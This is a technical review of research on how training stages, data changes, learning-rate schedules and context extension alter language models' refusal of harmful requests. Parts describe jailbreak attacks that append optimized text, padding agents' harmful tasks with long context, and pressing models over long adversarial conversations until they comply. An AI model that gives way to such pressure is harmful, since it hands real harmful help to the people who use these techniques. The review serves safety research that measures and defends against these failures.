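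Learning-rate decay and weight averaging are not fully interchangeable, because a real decay also changes the weights at which later gradients are computed. In *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an image-generating model usually did best with both. Adding a decay to averaging improved the images from four of five starting points and made them slightly worse from the fifth.

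Averaging checkpoints could help explain why a model's refusal rate changes during cooldown. Suppose the rate rises. If an average of checkpoints from before the cooldown refuses as often as the model does after it, the cooldown probably only removed noise. If it doesn't, the model probably learned something during the cooldown.

Developers often introduce new data when the learning rate begins to decay. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that the training loss dropped when the decay began, but could not separate the effect of the falling rate from those of a new data mixture and a doubled input length.

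Warmup matters less at a restart than one might expect. Gupta and colleagues started one run at the peak learning rate, with no warmup. The loss spiked in the first few iterations, but after 50 billion tokens the run looked much like the runs with warmup.

For models trained from scratch at high learning rates, a long warmup can improve results much later in training. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, found pairs of runs in which the one with the longer warmup was behind at first and ahead later. They explain this with the same quadratic loss. At a peak rate with ηa = 1.9, a step leaves 81% of the loss in that direction, because the weight overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side. At half that rate, a step leaves only 0.25%. A slow warmup spends longer at these intermediate rates and removes errors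 that would shrink slowly at the peak rate. A comparison made soon after warmup can therefore favour the run that later falls behind.

### The stability gap

*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) identified the stability gap, a temporary drop in performance on earlier tasks, by testing networks throughout training instead of only at the end of each task. The gap appeared on seven benchmarks and was larger when successive tasks had less in common.

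The usual explanation is that by the end of a stage, the network already does well on the old data, so the gradient from those data is close to zero. The new data produce a large gradient because the network hasn't learned them yet. The first steps therefore follow the new data almost entirely, even if every batch still contains old examples. As the weights move, the loss on the old data rises, and so does the gradient pulling the weights back. The gradient from the new data shrinks as the network learns them. Eventually the old data have enough influence on the updates for performance on them to recover.

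An invented example with two weights, x and y, shows this happening. The old task requires x + y = 0 and the new one requires x = 1, with losses of ½(x + y)² and ½(x − 1)². Setting x = 1 and y = −1 solves both perfectly. Training starts at x = y = 0 and minimizes the sum of the two losses with a learning rate of 0.1. In the first step only x moves, because the old task is already solved and the gradient for y is zero. The old loss rises from 0 to 0.041 by step 8, then falls to 0.002 by step 50 as y moves toward −1. Performance on the old task drops quickly and recovers slowly, even though the old data were present throughout and the two tasks are compatible.

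Experiments on real networks are consistent with this. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports a stability gap even when training continues on all the old data together with the new. The drop can also occur when the kind of data stays the same. *Chunking* (2023) split image datasets into pieces drawn from the same distribution, and accuracy dropped at the start of new pieces in nearly every experiment. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), four algorithms showed the drop after at least one change of task, and keeping the optimizer's state did not prevent it.

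For two of the algorithms, the researchers also tested linear mixtures of the weights from before and after a task. On average, performance on the first task stayed high across these mixtures, even though it had fallen steeply during training between the two checkpoints, a drop that testing only those checkpoints would have missed.

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained OpenLLaMA 3B on 50 billion tokens of medical text selected from the web and tested it every 5 billion tokens. Its accuracy on general common-sense questions fell at first and then recovered. More surprisingly, its accuracy on medical questions also fell over the first 5 billion tokens before rising above its original level. Its perplexity on medical articles improved the whole time, so a developer who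 watched only perplexity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the model was learning medicine but temporarily losing some of its general ability to follow instructions, which it needed to answer the questions. The V-shaped common-sense scores support this. They also found that, early in training, the bottom layers changed proportionally more than the top layers, which they associate with task-specific knowledge. This evidence is weaker, because one can infer little about any particular ability from changes in whole layers.

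A network's performance on its old data doesn't always recover after the training data changes. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained their smaller model on 200 billion tokens of German, its loss on the mostly English Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56 by the end of the run. Replaying Pile text as 25% of the training data kept the final loss to 2.33. When the new data was SlimPajama, which is much more similar to the Pile, the loss ended at 2.44 without replay and 2.23 with 5% replay. Replay can therefore prevent most of the lasting increase in loss, though it may not prevent the initial rise.

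### Making the switch gradual

If the dip comes from a sudden new gradient, phasing that gradient in should make the dip smaller. In the two-weight example, raising the new task's weight from zero to full strength over 50 steps lowers the peak in the old loss from 0.041 to about 0.015.

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, do this by blending the old objective into the new one:

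$$J_\alpha(\theta)=(1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{old}}(\theta)+\alpha\,J_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

The new objective's share, α, rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a chosen number of steps, after which training continues on the new objective alone. The test of the stability gap used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, split into five tasks of two classes each. A network trained on the tasks in turn, with some replay of old images continuing after each transition. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped much less with the gradual transition than with a hard switch.

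They also fine-tuned OLMo 1B, a small language model, on two sets of conversations and instructions. They started from several pretraining checkpoints because earlier research had found that models trained for longer can be harder to fine-tune. Results got worse with longer pretraining when the switch was hard, but held steady or improved with smoothing. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining data throughout also helped, so the precise blending schedule may matter less than avoiding a sudden break.

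Smoothing requires the old data or a substitute for them, though a developer who trains in stages usually still has the old data. The early steps also take more computation, and Patil and colleagues found that smoothing for too long left the model tied to outdated data.

### When to switch the data

The learning rate at a data switch determines how far each new batch can move the weights. If the rate is high, the first batches can do a lot of damage before further training on the old data reverses it. If the rate is very low, the model barely learns from the new data before training ends.

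Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues tested this trade-off in *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024), using a 15-billion-weight model already trained on 8 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 300 billion while the learning rate fell along a cosine curve from 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ to a hundredth of that. At some point in each run, they switched to a mixture with question-and-answer data and a larger share of data on the model's weak areas. Accuracy is the average over four benchmarks, and the token counts are calculated from the cosine formula.

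| Rate at the switch, relative to the start | Tokens left for the new mixture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full rate | 300 billion | 52.8 |
| 1/2 | 149 billion | 54.7 |
| 1/5 | 87 billion | 56.1 |
| 1/10 | 59 billion | 55.0 |
| 1/50 | 19 billion | 54.6 |

Switching to the new data mixture when the learning rate had fallen to a fifth of its starting value worked best, including in shorter runs of 100 billion tokens. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate, because models that switched later also trained on fewer tokens of the new mixture. Still, the model with the most new data did worst, so more new data alone did not help.

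Parmar and colleagues also found that any warmup at the start of this extra training lowered accuracy, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues needed to re-warm the learning rate to learn new data well. The results probably differ because Parmar's team mostly reused the original pretraining sources and added only 2.8 billion tokens of new material, so their model had less to gain from large steps.

OLMo 3 7B is closer to the first row of the table. Its mid-training has no warmup, so the new data arrive when the learning rate is at its highest for that stage. The choice may still have been sound, because the new data differ from the pretraining data far more than Parmar's did, and the model's mathematics scores rose greatly. But if the model's earlier abilities dipped, the first few hundred steps of mid-training would be a good place to look for the dip.

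### From loss to refusal and honesty

No published study seems to have tracked refusal or honesty through a learning-rate restart or cooldown while the data stayed the same. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) probably comes closest. It replaced the final cooldown of two small models with training on harmful documents annotated with written reflections. The learning rate still fell to zero, but the data and the loss calculation also changed, and the new stage ran almost three times as long as the original cooldown. Any effect on refusal could therefore come from the reflections rather than the learning rate. Patil and colleagues fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, but measured only the quality of the model's answers and how well it kept its general abilities.

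The link to safety is therefore an inference, and average loss is a poor guide to how strong the effect would be. A rise of 0.1 could mean that every correct token became about 10% less likely, or that 1% of them became about 22,000 times less likely and the rest didn't change. Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few tokens of its answer, so a large change in refusal could add very little to the average loss. Conversely, if a model is almost certain to refuse, some extra noise in its weights may raise the loss without visibly changing how often it refuses.

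The quadratic model can't predict the direction of a change in refusal either. Noise raises the loss on average because training has been pushing the loss down. Pretraining doesn't specifically push refusal up or down, so a restart could move it either way.

The stability gap suggests that if a model already refuses reliably and the next stage's data contain few refusals, refusal may fall early in that stage and recover later only if something in the training still rewards it. Guo's medical results make this more plausible, since the new data there didn't directly teach general instruction-following either.

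These mechanisms are probably strongest when the model has learned the least refusal. OLMo 3 7B's learning rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ at the start of mid-training, when the model has seen few examples of refusal. It is 5 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, which teaches refusal directly, then drops about 600-fold for DPO and stays very low in reinforcement learning. Gradient noise differs between objectives, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but learning-rate noise alone seems unlikely to cause a large loss of refusal at those later boundaries. The change of data and objective is a more likely cause. Learning-rate noise is more worrying when someone re-warms a finished assistant to a pretraining-level rate to teach it new material, as companies do when they adapt a model to a specialist field.

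## Do changes of data and context length late in pretraining alter refusal?

Changing the data late in pretraining can alter how often a model refuses, but the difference may not appear until a later stage of training. In the best experiment, copies of a small model were trained on different data at the end of pretraining, refused about equally often after SFT, and then diverged during preference training. No published study seems to have tested one model's refusal just before and just after context-length extension. Most research on long-context safety tests finished models on long prompts, which doesn't show how the extension itself changed refusal.

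### Six endings to one pretraining run

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, ran the kind of fork that can show cause. They work at EPFL and the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland. They took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B from about 49 billion tokens into its pretraining and made six copies. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what it had already seen, from a different source:

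- educational web pages
- web pages selected by a different filter
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic textbooks
- "normative" writing about how AI models should behave
- safety text, which described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers, and criticized or rewrote them

All six copies then went through the same SFT and DPO. SFT used 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal. DPO used 60,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset that mainly rewards helpfulness. The researchers repeated both stages with three random seeds.

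Their main measure is refusal erosion. Let R_b(θ) be the share of harmful requests in test set b that checkpoint θ refuses. For a branch c,

$$E_b(c)=R_b(\theta_c^{\text{SFT}})-R_b(\theta_c^{\text{DPO}})$$

If a branch refuses 90% of requests after SFT and 60% after DPO, its erosion is 30 points. The final refusal rate alone would not separate how much the branch refused before DPO from how much refusal DPO removed.

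After SFT, the web-text branch refused an average of 89.5% of harmful requests across three test sets, and the safety-text branch refused 88.2%. The two branches also scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and general ability. DPO then reduced refusal much more in the web-text branch.

| Test set | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
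| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The safety-text branch started about a point lower and finished about 7 points higher, at roughly 64% compared with 57%. The average difference varied little between seeds (standard deviation 0.9 points). These figures exclude BeaverTails prompts that also appeared in the safety text.

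They counted refusals by searching the start of each answer for ten set phrases. As a check, they also scored new answers to five sets of prompts with WildGuard, a trained classifier that labels answers by their meaning. The two methods agreed on 97 to 99% of answers, and the average difference in erosion fell only from 9.3 to 8.2 points.

After SFT, the differences in average refusal rate among the six branches were just large enough to be statistically significant (F = 3.3, where the threshold is 3.1 at the 5% level with three seeds per branch). These differences matter little for the main comparison, because the web-text branch had the higher refusal rate before DPO.

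### Which text helped, and when

The second kind of web page and the mathematical pages did not reduce the loss of refusals. The normative writing reduced it slightly on two test sets but made it worse on the third, even though it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. Exposure to refusal phrases therefore probably doesn't fully explain why the safety-text branch kept its refusals.

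The synthetic textbooks have nothing to do with safety, yet after DPO the branch trained on them had a refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety-text branch's. With three seeds, the test could have missed a moderate difference, and the textbooks helped much less on AdvBench. Still, text unrelated to safety may also make refusal harder to remove.

Lu and colleagues also ran SFT and DPO on a copy of the model with no extra pretraining. Its refusal fell by 37.8 points, more than in any of the 500-million-token branches they compared it with. Further pretraining of any kind therefore gave some protection, and the safety text increased it.

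The order of the training data made a large difference. Two more copies each trained on 500 million tokens of filtered web pages and 500 million of safety text, one with the safety text last and the other with it first. Average erosion was 20.9 points with the safety text last and 35.9 with it first. When the web pages came second, they were enough to remove the safety text's benefit.

### Other methods and models

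The same contrast between web text and safety text appeared when the researchers changed the later training or the model.

| Later training | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
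| UltraFeedback DPO on Pythia 1B | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 |

The reinforcement-learning runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works much like OLMo 3's RLVR. The reward was for correct arithmetic and was unrelated to safety. Both branches learned the task equally well, reaching about 59% accuracy on greatest common divisors and 40% on the puzzles, so weaker learning doesn't explain why the safety-text branch kept its refusals.

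Pythia 1B belongs to a different model family. After SFT, its safety-text branch refused 79.6% of requests and its web-text branch refused 84.3%, so the two were less well matched. After DPO, the safety-text branch refused 69.1% and the web-text branch refused 59.0%.

The effect shrank when the 500 million tokens came later in pretraining. In tests that included the overlapping prompts, the protection was 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point result had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true effect could easily be zero. Shrinking the 500-million-token window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint also reduced the protection, which was still clear with 50 million tokens but almost absent with 5 million. Lu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the window's size relative to earlier training and disappears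 when that ratio is around 0.01%.

Whole stages of a real run are well above that level. OLMo 3 7B's mid-training adds about 1.7% to its pretraining tokens, and its long-context stage adds about 0.8%. But those stages contain very little safety text. Only about 1% of the mid-training mixture came from the instruction dataset that includes safety prompts, an amount equal to roughly 0.017% of the pretraining tokens. If the pattern in the small model carries over, that little would probably give almost no protection.

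The safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, and it scored 0.9 points lower on general ability. A classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The safety text seems to have preserved a broad habit of refusing more than an ability to recognize harm. Both branches were also very weak models, scoring about 25% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing.

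### Differences that appear one stage later

A developer who tested the web-text and safety-text branches after SFT would have had no reason to prefer either for its refusals, because the difference appeared only during DPO. The concentration measure would correctly place the loss of refusal in the DPO stage, but it would not show that the size of the loss depended on data from two stages earlier.

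The 8.2-point protection is a difference between two differences:

$$(64.2-57.3)-(88.2-89.5)=6.9+1.3=8.2$$

The first bracket compares the branches after DPO, and the second compares them before it. Neither the late data nor DPO explains the result alone. The late data mattered because it changed how much DPO later removed.

Nobody yet knows what to measure after SFT to predict such a difference. In a check with one seed, DPO changed the weights of both branches by about the same amount, 0.17% of their size. Searching the model's activations for a single direction that tracks refusal did not clearly separate the branches either. For now, the only demonstrated way to reveal the difference is to run the next stage and test again.

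Late safety data can also have an immediate effect if they look more like the assistant's eventual task. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, trained Qwen3 base models on about 200 million tokens of documents, reasoning and answers that the models had written themselves. A quarter of the prompts were unsafe. In the 4-billion-weight model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 34.1% to 6.6% before any SFT. Qwen3's developers had already trained it on many trillions of tokens, so the new data were a much smaller share of its training than the share at which the effect on OLMo 2 disappeared. The format probably explains much of the difference, because half of the new material put complete answers in the model's chat template.

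The benefit of mid-training persisted through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with and without safety prompts mixed into the general prompts. Dropping the safety prompts lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the ordinary 4B model, but by only 1.4 points for the mid-trained model.

They also tried the same reasoning data in two training stages. Harmful requests succeeded 22.8% of the time when they used it for SFT, the same rate as with their standard SFT data, and 7.5% of the time when they used it for mid-training. Both runs started from the same base model, so the result depends on how the two stages train and not simply on which came first. Their mid-training computes the loss on every token, including the prompt, whereas SFT usually computes it only on the answer.

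### When to introduce safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether safety data work better when introduced at the start of pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. One model received safety data from the start. Others trained only on harmless text for the first 20% or 60% of tokens, then received safety data. A control trained only on harmless text throughout.

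The safety data was made with methods introduced in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). Another language model rewrote harmful web pages so that they explained why the content was dangerous, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs, the harmful passages also contained a special warning tag at random positions.

The researchers generated answers with ordinary top-k sampling and with SafeBeam. In top-k sampling, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones, choosing likelier tokens more often. SafeBeam keeps ten partial answers at a time and checks how likely the warning tag is to come next in each. It drops the half where the tag is most likely and continues the rest. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

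| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with optimized jailbreak text | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam can only work if the model has learned to associate the tag with harmful text. Introducing the tag early gives the model more training on this association. Consistent with that, a simple classifier could most easily distinguish safe from harmful text using the internal activations of models that had seen the tags from the beginning. Ordinary sampling does not use the tag directly, so it gains less from the extra training. Sam and colleagues suggest that very early safety data may also interfere with learning basic language and leave the model with shallow rules that later training can remove, but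 they did not test this explanation.

The jailbreak attacks add a string of text that an algorithm has optimized to make the model comply. SafeBeam resisted them best in models that started training on safety data late, even though those models associated the tag with harm less strongly. The best time to start the safety data therefore depends on the kind of attack as well as how the model generates answers.

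Models given safety data earlier also saw more of it. The researchers argue that quantity alone can't explain the results, because the models with the most safety data were not always the safest. But quantity could still explain them if an intermediate amount works best. To isolate timing, they would have to give each model the same amount of safety data at different points in pretraining. Their error bars come from repeatedly sampling answers, so they don't show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

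All three models with safety data were trained on it until the end of pretraining. The study therefore compares when the safety data started and can't show whether its effect would last if the data stopped halfway, as it did in the OLMo 2 order test. The study also tested finished pretraining runs rather than checkpoints on either side of the 20% or 60% switch, so refusal could have changed within a few hundred steps of the switch or slowly over the rest of training.

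### What changes when the inputs get longer

Context extension changes both the data and how the network represents position. Most current language models use rotary position encoding. The network compares tokens using lists of numbers grouped into pairs, and it rotates pair i of the token at position m by an angle mθᵢ. Only the difference between two tokens' angles affects the comparison, so the rotation encodes how far apart the tokens are. Each pair rotates at its own speed and completes a full turn every λᵢ = 2π/θᵢ tokens.

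A model trained on 8,192-token inputs has never seen the angles that its slowest pairs reach at position 60,000. The simplest solution, position interpolation, slows every pair down by the ratio of the new length to the old one, s. As *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024) explains, this also disturbs the fast pairs, which did not need the change. A common method called YaRN treats fast and slow pairs differently:

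$$\hat\theta_i=\left(\frac{1-\gamma_i}{s}+\gamma_i\right)\theta_i,\qquad \gamma_i=\frac{L/\lambda_i-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}$$

L is the old input length, α and β are thresholds, and γ stays between 0 and 1. Suppose L is 8,192, s is 8, α is 1 and β is 32. A pair that turns once every 100 tokens has L/λ = 82, so γ is 1 and its speed does not change. A pair that turns once every 10,000 tokens slows to an eighth of its old speed, and one that turns once every 500 tokens slows to about 56% of its old speed.

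The change should therefore have little direct effect on how the model processes a short harmful request. Between two tokens 100 positions apart, the dimension pair that originally made a full turn every 10,000 tokens used to rotate by 3.6 degrees and now rotates by 0.45 degrees. The fast pairs, which best distinguish nearby positions, stay the same. However, YaRN also rescales the attention scores, which affects prompts of every length. Refusal could in principle shift before the first gradient step, so a developer could test the model immediately after changing the encoding and again after training.

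Developers differ in what else they change when they extend the context. DeepSeek-V3's developers kept the learning rate at its final pretraining value of 7.3 × 10⁻⁶, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). They extended the inputs from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens over 1,000 steps, then to 128,000 over another 1,000. For the second extension, they cut the number of inputs per batch to a quarter, so each step still covered about 63 million tokens. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) found that developers usually extend the context in several increments, so one "long-context stage" may contain several transitions.

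The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a less controlled change. The model's developers changed the position encoding, added new long documents and started from an average of several checkpoints. A second long-context stage then introduced a mixture of science and mathematics data, with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

Long-context training data can include the model's first large quantity of assistant-style data. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), supervised fine-tuning data made up about 73% of the long-context pool, and more than half of that was mathematics. If refusal changed during such a stage, the example answers in the fine-tuning data would be at least as plausible a cause as the longer context. Ettinger and colleagues, by contrast, took OLMo 3's long documents from scientific PDFs, which are unlikely to teach a model much about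 refusing.

### The missing comparison

Two effects are easy to confuse. Let R be the refusal rate of a checkpoint from before or after the long-context stage, on short or long prompts. The effect of the training on ordinary requests is

$$R(\text{after},\text{short})-R(\text{before},\text{short})$$

The effect of a long prompt on the extended model is

$$R(\text{after},\text{long})-R(\text{after},\text{short})$$

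Even if the long-context stage doesn't lower a model's refusal rate, the model could still refuse far less often when a request comes with 100,000 tokens of text. Testing only the finished model would show this effect of the prompt, but not whether the long-context stage had changed refusal.

No published study seems to report a model's refusal rates both before and after its long-context stage. Latif and colleagues come close with their twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints, but the earliest is the released base model, which had already completed that stage. The 39.0% unsafe rate they measured for that model on SORRY-Bench therefore already includes any effects of mid-training and the long-context stage.

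The closest before-and-after measurement concerns truth instead of refusal. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports the error of probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. Error is the chance that a probe ranks a random true and false statement the wrong way round, so 0.5 is guessing. For OLMo 3 7B, the error was 0.151 at the end of pretraining, 0.105 at the end of mid-training and 0.111 in the released base model, after long-context training. Mid-training made true and false statements considerably easier to tell apart from the activations, and long-context training barely changed this. But probes measure what information the activations contain, not how the model behaves. A model can represent a statement as false and still assert it, and probe error is even weaker evidence of whether the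 model would refuse a harmful request.

The missing test is feasible because OLMo 3's intermediate checkpoints are public. A researcher could apply the same short SFT to the checkpoints from before and after the extension, then test both on the same harmful requests. The OLMo 2 results are a reason to add the same DPO to both and test again. LLM-jp-4's first context extension would help to separate the causes, because it did not change the data mixture or learning rate. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) would also help, because it compares two ways of extending one model, YaRN and a method that removes rotary encoding altogether. On a test with 64,000-token inputs, the version without rotary encoding scored 85.0 and the YaRN version scored 76.9. Comparing refusal in the two versions would show whether the choice of position encoding affects it.

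### Long prompts to finished models

Long prompts often make finished models less safe, though some published results exaggerate the drop. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 requests, each paired with a related document averaging about 5,400 words. Each model saw the request before the document in one prompt and after it in another, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. The comparison test used the request alone and required only one safe answer.

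Requiring two safe answers lowers the score even if the document has no effect. If a model answers safely 74% of the time and its two answers are independent, both will be safe 55% of the time. The last column gives the square of the score without a document.

| Model | Safe, request alone | Safe, with document | Expected from needing two safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
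| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The stricter scoring could explain most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but no more than about a third of it for the two small open models. A model's two answers to the same request are probably similar, so the true penalty from this scoring is smaller. The document can also change what the request means. For example, an instruction to summarize a method may be harmless until someone attaches the method. The researchers found that related documents were more dangerous than unrelated ones, and that safety also worsened with length. All of these models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

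Longer contexts can make agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, refuse more or less often. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out such requests. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the main text describes a fall by half. GPT-5 refused often at every length tested.

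GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but not necessarily because it had become more careful. Its performance on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Grok 4 Fast's performance on harmless tasks fell to zero, so its lower refusal rate didn't make it capable of carrying out harmful tasks. Both models performed better when the padding came before the task, which kept the instructions close to the point where the agent began to act.

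In long conversations, the content of earlier turns can also weaken refusal. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations (2026)* found that models which at first refused became much more likely to comply when a simulated user kept pressing. By then the conversations contained the models' own partial concessions and unsafe answers, which may have led to more, so the paper does not attribute the decline in refusal to length alone.

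### Training an aligned model on long inputs

Extending a model's context length after it has learned to refuse is probably riskier than extending it before. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning two aligned models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on harmless mathematics, code or movie-review data made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Harmless long documents could plausibly have the same effect, though the study did not test them.

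In another paper called *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six finished chat models on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Every version of the training included safety data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of long inputs. One useful comparison is between two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that received the same general long-context data and the same safety questions and answers. The safety questions came with long documents for one copy, and the researchers removed those documents for the other.

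On short adversarial prompts from SALAD-Bench, the original model gave safe answers 5.9% of the time, compared with 13.8% for a copy trained on the questions alone and 33.7% for a copy trained on the questions with documents. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar gap between the two copies, 14.7% against 35.7%. Training on long inputs therefore need not weaken refusal on short ones if it also includes safe answers. When Huang and colleagues combined the long-context data with BeaverTails, a set of short safety examples, Llama's score fell to 2.9%. The choice of safety data evidently mattered a great deal, but without a copy trained on the long-context data alone, it is unclear whether those data lowered the score.

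## How does refusal change between instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning?

Most refusal appears during SFT, provided the SFT data contain refusals. DPO and reinforcement learning usually change it less, and can raise or lower it depending on what the preference pairs or rewards favour. Most published measurements are too far apart in training to show how abruptly refusal changes.

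### Twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3

Latif and colleagues provide the most complete record, from tests of twelve OLMo 3 7B checkpoints. They took one answer at temperature zero to each of 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer gave real harmful help. The researchers also ran SORRY-Bench's own judge, which applies a different standard and counts many more answers as fulfilling the request.

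The Instruct versions answer directly, while the Think versions write out their reasoning first. The RL-Zero versions are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, each with a different set of reward prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
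| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
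| RL-Zero, general chat | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |
| RL-Zero, mixture | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |

In both main branches, the unsafe rate falls steeply between the base model and the end of SFT. That interval accounts for 75 to 91% of its total movement, depending on the branch and test set.

DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches. On AILuminate, the rate rose by 4.1 and 4.4 points, about four and three standard errors respectively. On SORRY-Bench, it rose by 2.3 and 3.3 points, less than two standard errors each, so these increases alone could be chance. But SORRY-Bench's own judge recorded increases of about 11 points in each branch on the same requests, so DPO probably did weaken refusal.

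The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. In the Think branch it reversed most of DPO's increase in the unsafe rate, even though its reward prompts had no safety category. In the Instruct branch the unsafe rate fell by 1.4 points on one test set and rose by 0.9 on the other, and neither change is distinguishable from noise. Latif and colleagues tested the Instruct SFT checkpoint twice with the same settings, and its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.0% in one run and 3.9% in the other. The finished Instruct model also scored 3.9%, so by this measure it may be no less safe than it was after SFT. On AILuminate the unsafe rate roughly doubled between SFT and the finished model, from 4.8% (5.4% in the repeat) to 9.8%, which is well outside the noise.

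The RL-Zero results show that the unsafe rate depends heavily on the reward. The same base model ended with an unsafe rate of 10.3% after training on instruction-following prompts and 55.7% after training on general chat. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is refusing, because a model trained to satisfy format checks might write answers with little content of any kind, harmful or not. Nobody seems to have tested this.

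Many of the 61% of base model answers that avoid giving harmful help may be rambling or off topic rather than refusals. In the general-chat result, the same model gave harmful help much more often once reinforcement learning had taught it to answer chat prompts. SFT presumably teaches a model to answer too, so the fall in harmful answers from 39.0% to 3.0% may understate how much it taught the model to refuse.

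After reinforcement learning, the Think model's unsafe rate was higher than the Instruct model's by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 points on AILuminate. Reasoning could explain the gap, but so could the models' different data and objectives. Prompt format may also affect comparisons with the base model, which received plain text while the others received a chat template. Checkpoints from the end of each stage can't show how quickly refusal appeared within SFT.

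### Thinking on and off

Qwen3 models can reason before answering or answer directly, and Latif and colleagues tested four sizes in both modes. Switching modes involves no training, so the differences help in judging a change of a few points after training. The unsafe rates in the table combine SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and all figures are percentages.

| Model size | Unsafe, thinking off | Unsafe, thinking on | Fulfilled, thinking off | Fulfilled, thinking on |
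|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 82.8 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | 50.6 | 72.8 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | 31.3 | 53.2 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | 37.1 | 58.6 |

The increase in the unsafe rate was statistically significant for the three smaller models and just short of significant for the 8B model. When the researchers also counted harmful content in the reasoning, the increases grew to 5–13 points.

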